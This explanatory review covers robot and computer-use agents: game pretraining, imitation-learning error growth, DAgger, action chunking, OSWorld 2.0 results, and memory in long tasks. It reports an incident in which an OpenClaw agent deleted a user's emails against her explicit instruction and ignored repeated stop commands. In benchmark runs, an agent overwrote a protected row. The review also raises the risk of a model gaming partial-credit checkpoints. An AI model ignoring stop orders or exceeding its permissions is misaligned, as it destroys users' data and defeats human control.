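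The pattern was reversed on a simulated navigation benchmark, where the human recordings left success unchanged at 75.3% and the YouTube data raised it to 83.3%. On Meta-World, another set of simulated arm tasks, game training helped with the hardest tasks but slightly lowered success on the easy ones, from 55.4% to 53.6%, or to 52.1% with the YouTube data.

The team also tested a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a box. It succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts (70%) without game training and 24 of 30 (80%) with it. The 95% intervals, 52% to 83% and 63% to 90%, overlap substantially, so this experiment can't establish that game training helped.

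*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Shan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar method on InternVLA-A1.5, a model that could already control robots. The model learned from 223 hours of D2E's human recordings to predict the player's next actions and, with the help of a video model, what the game would show over the following second. After the same robot training, the version with game experience succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 LIBERO attempts (90.6%), compared with 1,718 (85.9%) for the original.

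The average improved, but results varied widely between tasks. Success rose on 24 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on six. The robot placed two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in 24, down from 42.

The two projects also differ in where games helped. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains on long tasks, whereas Shan and colleagues found a gain of only 2.4 points on long tasks and the largest gains on the Spatial and Object suites. In both projects, the model trained on games also received more training in total than its comparison model. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their result can't separate the value of the game data from that of extra training. A fairer test would give the comparison model an equal amount of training on other data, such as ordinary video.

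### Giving the wrong kind of answer

A combined model can also fail by producing an output that belongs to another task. In *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested Magma, the robot model π0 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions about images, a cooperative cooking game, software function calls and recorded robot actions. Magma often answered questions with coordinates instead of the required word or label. The team thinks the model confused these questions with its training on marks and traces. More explicit instructions did not solve the problem.

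Software can prevent some of these errors by restricting a model to valid outputs, as it did when RT-2 controlled a robot. This works when the required type of output is specified in advance, but not when the model must choose whether to answer a question, click a button or move an arm.

π0 had largely lost its ability to produce language. More than 90% of its answers to image and language tasks were invalid, and it often repeated the fragment "increa". The test was an unusual one for π0, because its designers had disconnected text generation. Guruprasad and colleagues put its parameters back into the original language model to test what remained.

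Losing language ability matters if a robot also has to use digital tools, for instance to look up an order before fetching a part. π0 scored near zero on the function-calling test, in which a model must write commands over several turns of a conversation, for example to create a folder and move a file into it. Guruprasad and colleagues did not run GPT-5 on this test, but they cite a score of 37.4% from the test's public leaderboard, so even the general-purpose model was far from reliable with such tools in 2025.

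GPT-5 also had the lowest error in predicting recorded robot actions. This doesn't show that robot training is unnecessary, because GPT-5's instructions included the range and average of each movement, and no robot carried out its predictions. A robot could still miss a cup even if the average error were small.

### The case for separate specialists

Specialist models for screens and robots can already have a great deal of training in common. Both of OmniActor's specialists started from Qwen2-VL, so they had the same general training on images and text. A developer who keeps them separate gives up only the possible benefits of combining the later training on actions.

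A developer who trains one model for both screens and robots has to choose a single base model, whereas separate models can each use the base that suits them. When Yang, Zeng and colleagues replaced OmniActor's base, Qwen2-VL, with the newer Qwen2.5-VL, its score on the screen benchmark GUI-Odyssey rose from 66.0% to 81.0%, but its score on the robot benchmark LIBERO-90 fell from 69.5% to 65.2%. UI-TARS-7B, which specializes in screens, scored 87.0% on GUI-Odyssey, higher than either version of OmniActor, although OmniActor did better on AndroidControl-High, another screen benchmark.

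In the same comparison, Magma completed 34.7% of attempts on LIBERO-90 after further training on each benchmark's data, while the weakest robot specialist completed 46.6%. Yang, Zeng and colleagues did this training themselves, and Magma's developers might have obtained a better result.

Combining the domains can also make a robot do unnecessary computation. OmniActor enlarged LIBERO's images from 256 by 256 to 448 by 448 pixels to match the screen data, which roughly tripled the number of pixels without adding detail. A computer-use agent needs high resolution to read small text, but a robot arm often benefits more from a quick decision.

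Specialist models are also easier to maintain, because updating the screen agent leaves the robot's policy unchanged. If the two share parameters, retraining to fix a problem with dropdown menus can also change how the robot grasps a cup. The developer then has to repeat the robot trials, including the slow ones with real objects. A language model can still coordinate separate models by calling each one when it is needed, much as Astra called ready-made movement skills in Huh and colleagues' kitchen robot.

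## How small errors accumulate, and acting in blocks of steps

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 steps in a row right.

Real computer work can take far more than 100 steps. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's benchmark of long computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when taking one action at a time. To finish a 318-step task half the time, a model would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time (0.5^(1/318)). To finish it nine times out of ten, it would need 99.97%. Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of the tasks, which implies a per-step success rate of about 99.4%. By this arithmetic, cutting its mistakes from six per thousand steps to two would raise its completion rate from 14% to about half.

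The calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. By this calculation, a robot that makes 90 decisions while moving a cup, and gets each one right 99% of the time, would succeed in only 40% of attempts. Yet several VLAs succeed in over 95% of attempts on the original LIBERO tasks. If a robot moves its hand two millimetres too far, it can usually correct the error after the next image. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrected nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.9%, and it would finish a 100-step task 90% of the time.

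The calculation also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, which is often too optimistic. An agent that types a taxi fare into the date field may then "correct" the wrong entry or use it in a total. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, computer-use agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Averaging per-step accuracy over different tasks can mislead too. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99% per step. A model with 99% accuracy on every task would finish 37% of them, but this one finishes 57% because its errors are concentrated in the harder half.

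### The cost of leaving the demonstrated path

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a model learns from an expert's demonstrations, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. The demonstrations contain only situations that the expert reached. The model's first mistake can take it somewhere else, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another.

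Let ε be the average probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations the expert visits. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The argument has three steps:

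1. Until its first mistake, the model is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate at that step of the demonstrations.
2. After the first mistake, training guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the model pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The error rates add up to Tε, which gives T²ε.

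Costs of this order can really occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence and uses each output to produce the next. The expected number of wrong outputs is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula assumes that a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would produce an average of 0.1 wrong outputs in 100 steps, but the formula gives 4.7. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises this to 17.7, almost four times as many.

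### Collecting corrections where the model goes wrong

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the expert rarely gets into trouble. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects examples in the situations that the model itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and a program records every situation it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
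3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the right action.
4. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take over some steps so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

To see why this helps, let ε be the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Imagine that the model performs the first few steps and the expert does the rest, then move the handover one step later. The two versions differ only in one action. If the model chooses the wrong action there, the total cost rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover through all T steps gives

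J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If an expert can set a tipped cup upright in three steps, u is about 3 however long the task is, and the bound grows linearly with T. If the cup breaks, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that the expert can correct.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a policy that steered five times a second. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck in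 the same way during training and learned to get out.

The drawback is that an expert has to spend time working out what the right action would have been in hundreds of odd situations, and a real robot has to get into those situations first. Computer-use agents are better suited to this, because their test environments are easy to reset.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later showed that the quadratic growth in error is avoidable even without corrections. They studied the logarithmic loss (−log π), which OpenVLA and other language-model-based policies use. Their main result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that a single policy used at every step can represent the expert. If the task is scored only as a success or failure at the end, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the task's length, provided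 longer tasks don't make the policy harder to learn. If each step is scored separately, the number grows linearly with length.

This result is compatible with the earlier one. Ross and Bagnell started from a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues started from the number of demonstrations and bounded the error over whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, DAgger-style corrections cannot improve on this result. But they think corrections probably help in practice, in ways that current theory is too coarse to describe.

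### When deviations grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires that, most of the time, the model's choices exactly match the expert's. That is realistic when the choice is which button to press, but a hand movement can take any value in a range, so the model is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting deviations can grow exponentially.

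A simplified example with invented numbers shows how small errors can accumulate. Suppose a robot arm's motor controller removes a tenth of any deviation from the intended path at every step. The demonstrator never left the path, so the recordings contain no examples of correcting a deviation. The trained policy happens to react in the wrong direction and adds a fifth of the deviation at each step. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A one-millimetre deviation grows to 97 millimetres in 48 steps, even though the policy's actions on the demonstrated path are perfect.

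Simchowitz and colleagues show that better training on the same demonstrations can't always prevent small errors from accumulating. They construct two systems whose demonstrations don't reveal which one the model is controlling. The expert for each system keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates the expert destabilises one of the two systems.

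The proof applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and choose one action at a time, with no randomness or with the same amount of randomness everywhere. It doesn't cover policies that execute blocks of actions, or diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary from state to state. If the system is unstable by itself, like a robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing, the errors of any method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations grow exponentially in the worst case. However, ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the area around the expert's path.

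In a simulation of a system built to be this difficult, a standard imitation policy accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight improved it further. But sending no commands, or random ones, ended with smaller errors than any of the trained policies. The simulation therefore supports the theory about how errors grow, but it isn't evidence that diffusion policies or acting in blocks make a robot reliable.

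### Executing several actions before looking again

An action chunk is a block of future actions that the model predicts from a single observation. In a typical system, control works as follows:

1. The model receives the current image and instruction and predicts a block of, say, 16 movements.
2. The robot executes the first eight in order. The model does not use any new images during this time.
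3. The program discards the other eight movements, takes a new image and asks the model for another block.

The number of movements a policy predicts and the number it executes are separate settings. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of blocks through two robot policies from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy. ACT predicted blocks of movements for delicate work with two arms, and Diffusion Policy generated movements by removing noise. VLAs such as π0 and OpenVLA-OFT adopted the practice of producing a block at a time.

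Chunks can stop the growth in the example above because the model reacts to a deviation less often, which leaves the motor controller time to remove it. Suppose the mistaken reactions within a block shrink by 30% from one action to the next, as they would if the model predicted that the deviation was disappearing. After a block of ℓ actions, the deviation is 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ times its original size. Leaving aside any new errors, a deviation of one millimetre develops as follows:

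| Actions executed per observation | Deviation after 48 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 mm |
| 4 | 2.3 mm |
| 8 | 0.27 mm |
| 16 | 0.05 mm |

Blocks of four are too short here, since the deviation still grows slowly. With blocks of eight it shrinks.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the blocks are long enough, the error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, no matter how long the task is. Fairly short blocks are long enough, and lengthening them further adds little.

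The proof requires the system to settle down by itself when the policy doesn't react. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition, because the model commands a hand position and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. But the controller doesn't stabilize the objects the arm handles, so a cup that starts to tip can still fall over.

To test the prediction, Zhang and colleagues used a difficult simulated task called "tool hang". They trained policies on 100 demonstrations to predict blocks of different lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot executed. Executing slightly longer blocks greatly increased success. Predicting longer blocks but executing only one action at a time had a much smaller effect. The policies received the complete state of the simulation instead of camera images, so the benefit can't have come from making up for hidden information.

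By contrast, executing actions in blocks worked very badly for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising controller, because small deviations grew while the policy wasn't reacting. The right block length therefore depends on the robot and its controller, and a length that works for an arm may make a legged robot fall.

Even on a stable arm, the robot can't respond to anything unexpected during a block. At six movements a second, a block of eight lasts 1.3 seconds. If the cup slips out of the gripper during the second movement, the robot makes the other six as if it were still holding the cup. Time spent computing the next block can make this worse. Acting in blocks also doesn't correct a wrong choice of target, so a model that heads for the familiar soup instead of the sauce will do so for the whole block.

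Acting in blocks of steps reduces error growth and gives a slow model more time to compute. It also helps with pauses in demonstrations. If a demonstrator stops for a moment, the recording contains several identical images labelled "don't move". A model that chooses one movement at a time can get stuck at that point, while a longer block can carry it past the pause.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

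When a system is unstable, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances while the expert is acting. For example, the expert chooses to move ten millimetres to the left, a program moves the robot twelve, and the dataset records ten. The expert's next action corrects the deviation, so the dataset contains a correction that ordinary demonstrations lack.

The dataset must record the movement the expert intended, not the disturbed one. In the HalfCheetah experiments, training on the disturbed movements severely hurt performance, while training on the intended ones improved it. The dataset should also include some undisturbed runs, because noise can push the robot systematically away from the expert's usual path, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs would have too few examples of that path.

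With an equal mix of the two, the worst-case error grows linearly with the length of the task rather than exponentially. The proof assumes that the system and the policy respond smoothly to small changes, which is doubtful when a finger first touches an object. In simulated running tasks, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, which needs the expert again after every round.

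The experts in these simulations were trained policies, so they could easily repeat a task with added noise. With human demonstrators, every noisy run takes extra time, and a random jerk could spill a full glass. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

### Batches of commands on a screen

A computer-use agent that sends its commands in a batch also acts several times before it looks at the screen again. *OSWORLD 2.0* tested two Claude models on the same 108 tasks, with and without batches. A step is one round in which the model observes the screen and responds.

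| Model | Commands sent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Commands per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | In batches | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Singly | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In batches | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Singly | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |

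Both models completed more tasks with batches, but only about two more for Opus 4.8 and five more for Opus 4.7. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8's best result alone runs from about 14% to 29%. Partial scores, which give credit for unfinished work, rose 5.5 points with batches for Opus 4.8 but stayed about the same for Opus 4.7.

When they used batches, Opus 4.8 also sent two and a half times as many commands, and Opus 4.7 nearly twice as many. Every run had a limit of 500 steps, and a batch counted as one step, so batching let the agents do more within the limit. Any real gain could have come from that extra work rather than from looking at the screen less often.

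The clearest benefit is fewer rounds. Opus 4.8 needed 46% fewer steps and Opus 4.7 needed 49% fewer, at slightly lower cost. Each round takes time, and in each one the screen may change before the agent acts.

The theory of chunking on robots doesn't explain these results, because filling in a form involves no physical path to drift from and no motor controller to correct a misplaced click. The risk within a block is still similar. If the first click in a batch selects the wrong field, the agent may fill in five fields wrongly before it sees the next screenshot. Stopping the batch at the first failure doesn't prevent this, because a misplaced click counts as a success. Batches therefore suit predictable sequences, such as filling in a form whose fields the agent has already located. A fresh screenshot is worth the extra round before a payment or a deletion.

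### Learning from the model's own attempts

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning has the advantage that the model learns in the situations its own mistakes create, but it needs a score for each attempt instead of an expert's label for each situation. The idea is older than VLAs. Liang and colleagues point to QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned from large numbers of attempts on real robots. Since 2025, developers have increasingly applied the method to foundation models that have already learned to act.

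The 2025 study *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* compared reinforcement learning with imitation on OpenVLA in simulation. Reinforcement learning did better when the instructions or the conditions in which the robot moved were changed, and about as well when the appearance of the scene was changed. This makes sense if the main benefit of reinforcement learning is practice at recovering from errors, since a change in appearance, such as a new tablecloth, doesn't require any recovery.

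On screens, Sun and colleagues reported gains from training in disturbed environments. These gains fit the same explanation, because clean demonstrations leave out pop-ups and accidental clicks. But reinforcement learning may account for only part of them, since the model also gained a second role as a checker. On single clicks, where errors can't accumulate, GroundGUI improved little in its final training stages, which included reinforcement learning.

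Accumulated errors matter most in long tasks, which are also the hardest to learn from in this way. A single score at the end doesn't show which of 318 steps was wrong. With pass-or-fail scores, a model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, as with GroundGUI's groups of eight clicks. All eight attempts fail in 30% of such groups if the model succeeds at a task 14% of the time, and in 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time. In *OSWORLD 2.0*'s analysis by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

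Partial credit would give the model something to learn from, and the benchmark already scores an average of 27 checkpoints per task. But agents that used more computation on these tasks mostly earned more partial credit without finishing many more of them, so a model trained on partial scores might learn to complete the easy checkpoints without submitting the claim. A model can learn from demonstrations even when it rarely succeeds on its own, which is a good reason to begin with imitation and add reinforcement learning once the model sometimes finishes the task.

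## Memory and changing state in long tasks

In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's reimbursement rules, match emailed receipts to bank charges, copy the employee's details from an earlier report and enter everything in an old web portal. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. By the time the agent reaches the last page, most of the information it needs is no longer on the screen.

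The agent has to remember the user's constraints, such as a request to submit nothing else. It has to keep track of what it has already done, or it may upload the same receipt twice. It also has to remember facts from pages it has closed, such as the account code for taxis, and detect when one goes out of date.

In the formula for a policy, the history hₜ carries all of this. A long task rarely leaves room for the complete history, so many systems keep a shorter memory m and update it at every step:

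mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function f combines the old memory with the latest action and observation. It can safely discard anything that won't affect later choices, but nobody knows in advance what that is.

### Ways to carry the past forward

The simplest method is to keep every screenshot and action in the context window, which is the amount of text and images a model can process at once. If a screenshot takes 1,000 tokens, the 318 steps that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged on these tasks would produce 318,000 tokens of screenshots. The model would also process the growing record again at every step, about 51 million tokens in all, although caching reduces the computation for much of that. This method keeps all the information, but the model may still miss the line it needs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability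 to find and use information as the history grows.

A program can instead keep only selected frames, usually the latest few. This takes little computation and works well when the model only needs to know what just happened. But if an account code was on page two of the rules and the program keeps five screenshots, the code is gone six steps later unless the model wrote it down. Keeping the frames that changed most can miss small edits, such as a corrected digit in a budget, because they change very few pixels.

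Many agents summarise older material when the context window fills up, a process called compaction. A summary can cover hours of work in a page, but it may drop exact amounts or conditions, and repeated summaries increase that risk. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a particular constraint, the constraint would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them.

An agent can avoid this by saving the exact account code in a separate file or database and retrieving it an hour later. But it must recognise at the time that the code matters, and later remember to look it up. A note can also become wrong without any sign, as when a manager changes the budget after the agent has saved it.

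A network can compress the past into a fixed number of learned memory tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words. This suits robots, since a hand's path is hard to describe in words. Training determines what the tokens preserve, so they may omit something that never mattered in the training tasks. A person also can't read them to check that an instruction such as "don't spill" is still there.

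### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. In posts that Willison reproduced, she recalled asking it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show her asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop three times within about three minutes, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

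Yue infers that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened. Its article, *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, suggests that the agent may have skipped her latest request and gone back to its instructions for the test inbox.

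The agent's reply to Yue doesn't establish whether compaction had removed her rule. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That seems to contradict her account, but her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer either way.

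Lost memory also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The agent later saved her rule in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Saving the rule there would help if compaction was the cause. If the agent still had the rule and acted against it, only a restriction outside the model, such as an account without permission to delete, would have protected her inbox.

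### Workflows that last for hours

OSWorld 1.0 hardly tests memory, because its median task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. The leading agents now complete most of its tasks. The best scored 90.2% in August on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

XLANG Lab built the 108 workflows of *OSWORLD 2.0* to be longer and less tidy. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and fills them with consistent records. In some tasks, a program sends the agent new messages while it works. In others, the files don't contain everything the agent needs, so it has to ask a user simulated by a language model.

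The benchmark gives each agent two scores, which Epoch AI explains on its results page. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passed. An agent that fills in 26 of 27 items correctly on every claim would have a partial score of about 96% and a binary accuracy of zero.

In June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit overall, which works out to an average of about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned 49.5% partial credit, using about a sixth as many output tokens. Opus 4.8's main advantage was that it more often finished the tasks it made progress on.

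Completion fell sharply with length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in the lab's comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. This doesn't prove that the models forgot anything, because a constant risk of failure per minute would also make long tasks much harder to complete. At a constant risk, an agent with a 22% chance of getting through 45 minutes of work would have only about a 0.4% chance of getting through 163 minutes. Length also isn't the only difficulty. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that agents averaged less than 30% partial credit on each.

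### Facts that are hidden or have changed

The records of individual attempts are better evidence about memory. XLANG Lab labelled the tasks with ten kinds of difficulty and checked whether three models had reached each difficulty and failed because of it. It concluded that all current agents are weak at finding facts that the instruction doesn't state, tracking many items, resolving contradictions between sources, and keeping up with changes.

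The scores only partly support this. Opus 4.7 earned about 45% partial credit on tasks whose state changes, slightly more than on tasks that need visual precision (43.9%) or media editing (44.0%). Such small differences mean little because only ten tasks have changing state and a task can have several labels.

In one purchase-order task, for example, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed an approval from one employee. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. In general, once an early decision had become part of their plan, agents often failed to go back and repair it in response to later messages. This fits the finding that they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

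In the reimbursement task, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but the daily allowances and attachments were no longer exact when it submitted the claim. The lab attributes such losses to agents keeping the task's state only in their compressed reasoning. Some failures look similar but have another cause. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for missing financial evidence. A better memory would not have helped, because they had never seen that evidence.

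### Later scores and an easier benchmark

In September 2026, OpenAI reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Astra's figure as a partial score on the offline subset of an August release, so it is not the share of tasks Astra completed. The most comparable figure from June is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

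Other companies have published both scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks with a partial score of 77.9%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reported 28.25% and 73.0% for its own agent. Steel.dev marks both results as self-reported. The results suggest that agents complete more of these workflows than they did in June, but still fewer than half.

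Scores are much higher on another recent benchmark of long tasks. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, in which the agent must complete the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones. A language model judges from the record of each attempt which subgoals the agent completed, and its verdicts on individual subgoals matched those of human annotators 94.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks and Opus 4.8 did so in 77.7%, a difference of about six tasks.

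Opus 4.8 completed only 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time, so this benchmark evidently measures something different from OSWorld-Pro. It averaged 67 steps per task on OSWorld-Pro and 191 on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld-Pro gives credit for a subgoal if any step completes it, so an agent could enter the right amount, later overwrite it, and still get credit. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state, which makes it the better test of whether an agent keeps its work consistent to the end.

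The step-by-step record shows wasted steps that a final score would not. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8.

### Why past frames can make a robot worse

Robots need memory for similar reasons. A cup may disappear behind the robot's arm, and a pot of soup looks the same before and after the robot adds salt. OpenVLA receives only the current image. Adding earlier frames has often made imitation policies worse, even though the previous few seconds of video can show what the current image lacks.

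A demonstrator's next movement usually resembles the last one. Suppose a robot makes 90 decisions while it moves a cup to the sink, and the demonstrator clearly changes direction or moves the gripper at only six of them. A model that always repeats the previous movement would match the demonstration at 84 of the 90 steps, or 93%, without finding the cup. A model can learn to do this if it sees two successive images, because together they reveal the previous movement, while a single image contains little information about it.

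During training, the previous movement was the demonstrator's and therefore almost always sensible. When the robot works alone, the previous movement is its own. If it follows the shortcut of repeating that movement, it tends to stay stopped once it has stopped, and to keep going when it is moving past the cup. The model has treated something that merely accompanies the right action as the reason for it, an error called causal confusion.

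*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the light may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. Covering the dashboard gives the model less information but makes it drive better. When the researchers added the previous action to the picture in Atari games, the imitating models played worse.

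Copying the last movement works less well when a model predicts actions in chunks. If the six changes are spread at random, repeating the last movement is right 93% of the time for a single step but only about a third of the time for a whole chunk of 16 steps. Training a model to predict chunks therefore pushes it more strongly to use information from the scene.

### Giving a robot a useful memory

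Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often fail to learn how future actions depend on past ones, which is the opposite of copying past actions too much. They train the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones, so that it has to use the history.

The robot can also use this while it works. The policy generates several candidates, each with its own version of the past and a plan for the future. The program knows what the robot really did, so it chooses the candidate k with the smallest error about the past:

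‖âₖ(past) − a(past)‖²

If the robot has already put one scoop of sugar in a cup, a candidate that doesn't reproduce the scooping movement is probably a poor guide to what the robot should do next. Torne and colleagues report that the method tripled the success of diffusion policies with long histories, across six simulated and four real tasks. Requiring a model to recall its past actions could encourage copying in a policy that already relies on them too much.

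*MemoryVLA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) stores learned tokens from earlier moments in a memory bank. At each step, the model retrieves the entries most relevant to the current image, and a learned gate controls how strongly to mix them in. When the bank is full, the model merges the two most similar neighbouring entries. This saves space when nothing is happening, but it could blur the record of whether the robot has pressed a button, since the button can look almost identical before and after.

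On real robots, the gain over the earlier model CogACT was 26 percentage points on long tasks that depend on what happened before and about 9 points on general tasks. A larger gain on the history-dependent tasks would be expected if the memory works. Ordinary LIBERO tasks can barely show this benefit because models that see only the current image already complete over 95% of them.

Physical Intelligence's *MEM* (2026) uses separate memories for short and long periods. A video encoder compresses the last several seconds, which helps when the robot's arm blocks its view of an object. For longer periods, the model keeps a written record of events, such as which ingredients it has already fetched. With both memories, robots carried out tasks lasting up to about fifteen minutes, including cleaning a kitchen. However, the robot can repeat or skip a step if the written record is wrong.

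### Longer context or a separate record

The strongest case for explicit tracking on computers comes from Ma and colleagues, who divide the work among three roles. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, each marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It gives one subtask at a time to an executor that starts with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the result without changing it, and only what the auditor confirms can count as completed. The program discards the executor's history after each round.

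When analysing network traffic in one task, the ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box wasn't responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the separate record, the manager listed the evidence still missing, and later executors looked for that evidence directly. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks with the method, up from three without it. The comparison is uneven, because the ordinary agent took single actions on the screen, while the new system could also use a command line and produced 3.6 times as many output tokens. On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed five more with the method, an increase from 20.6% to 35.3%.

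WeaveBench, which mixes screen and command-line work, allows a fairer test because both versions used the same model and the same underlying agent program. Success rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, with 2.3 times as many tokens. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens, so the gains don't always require more computation. But the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor were all added at once, so the results can't separate the effect of better memory from that of better checking.

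A longer context still has the advantage of preserving details that nobody recognised as important at the time, whereas a separate record contains only what its writer chose to include. In one spreadsheet repair task, for example, the agent needed screenshots of the errors from before the repair. It could not have recovered them from a record containing only "formula fixed". The record in this task worked because the manager had listed the screenshots as a pending requirement, and the executor took them before making the repair.

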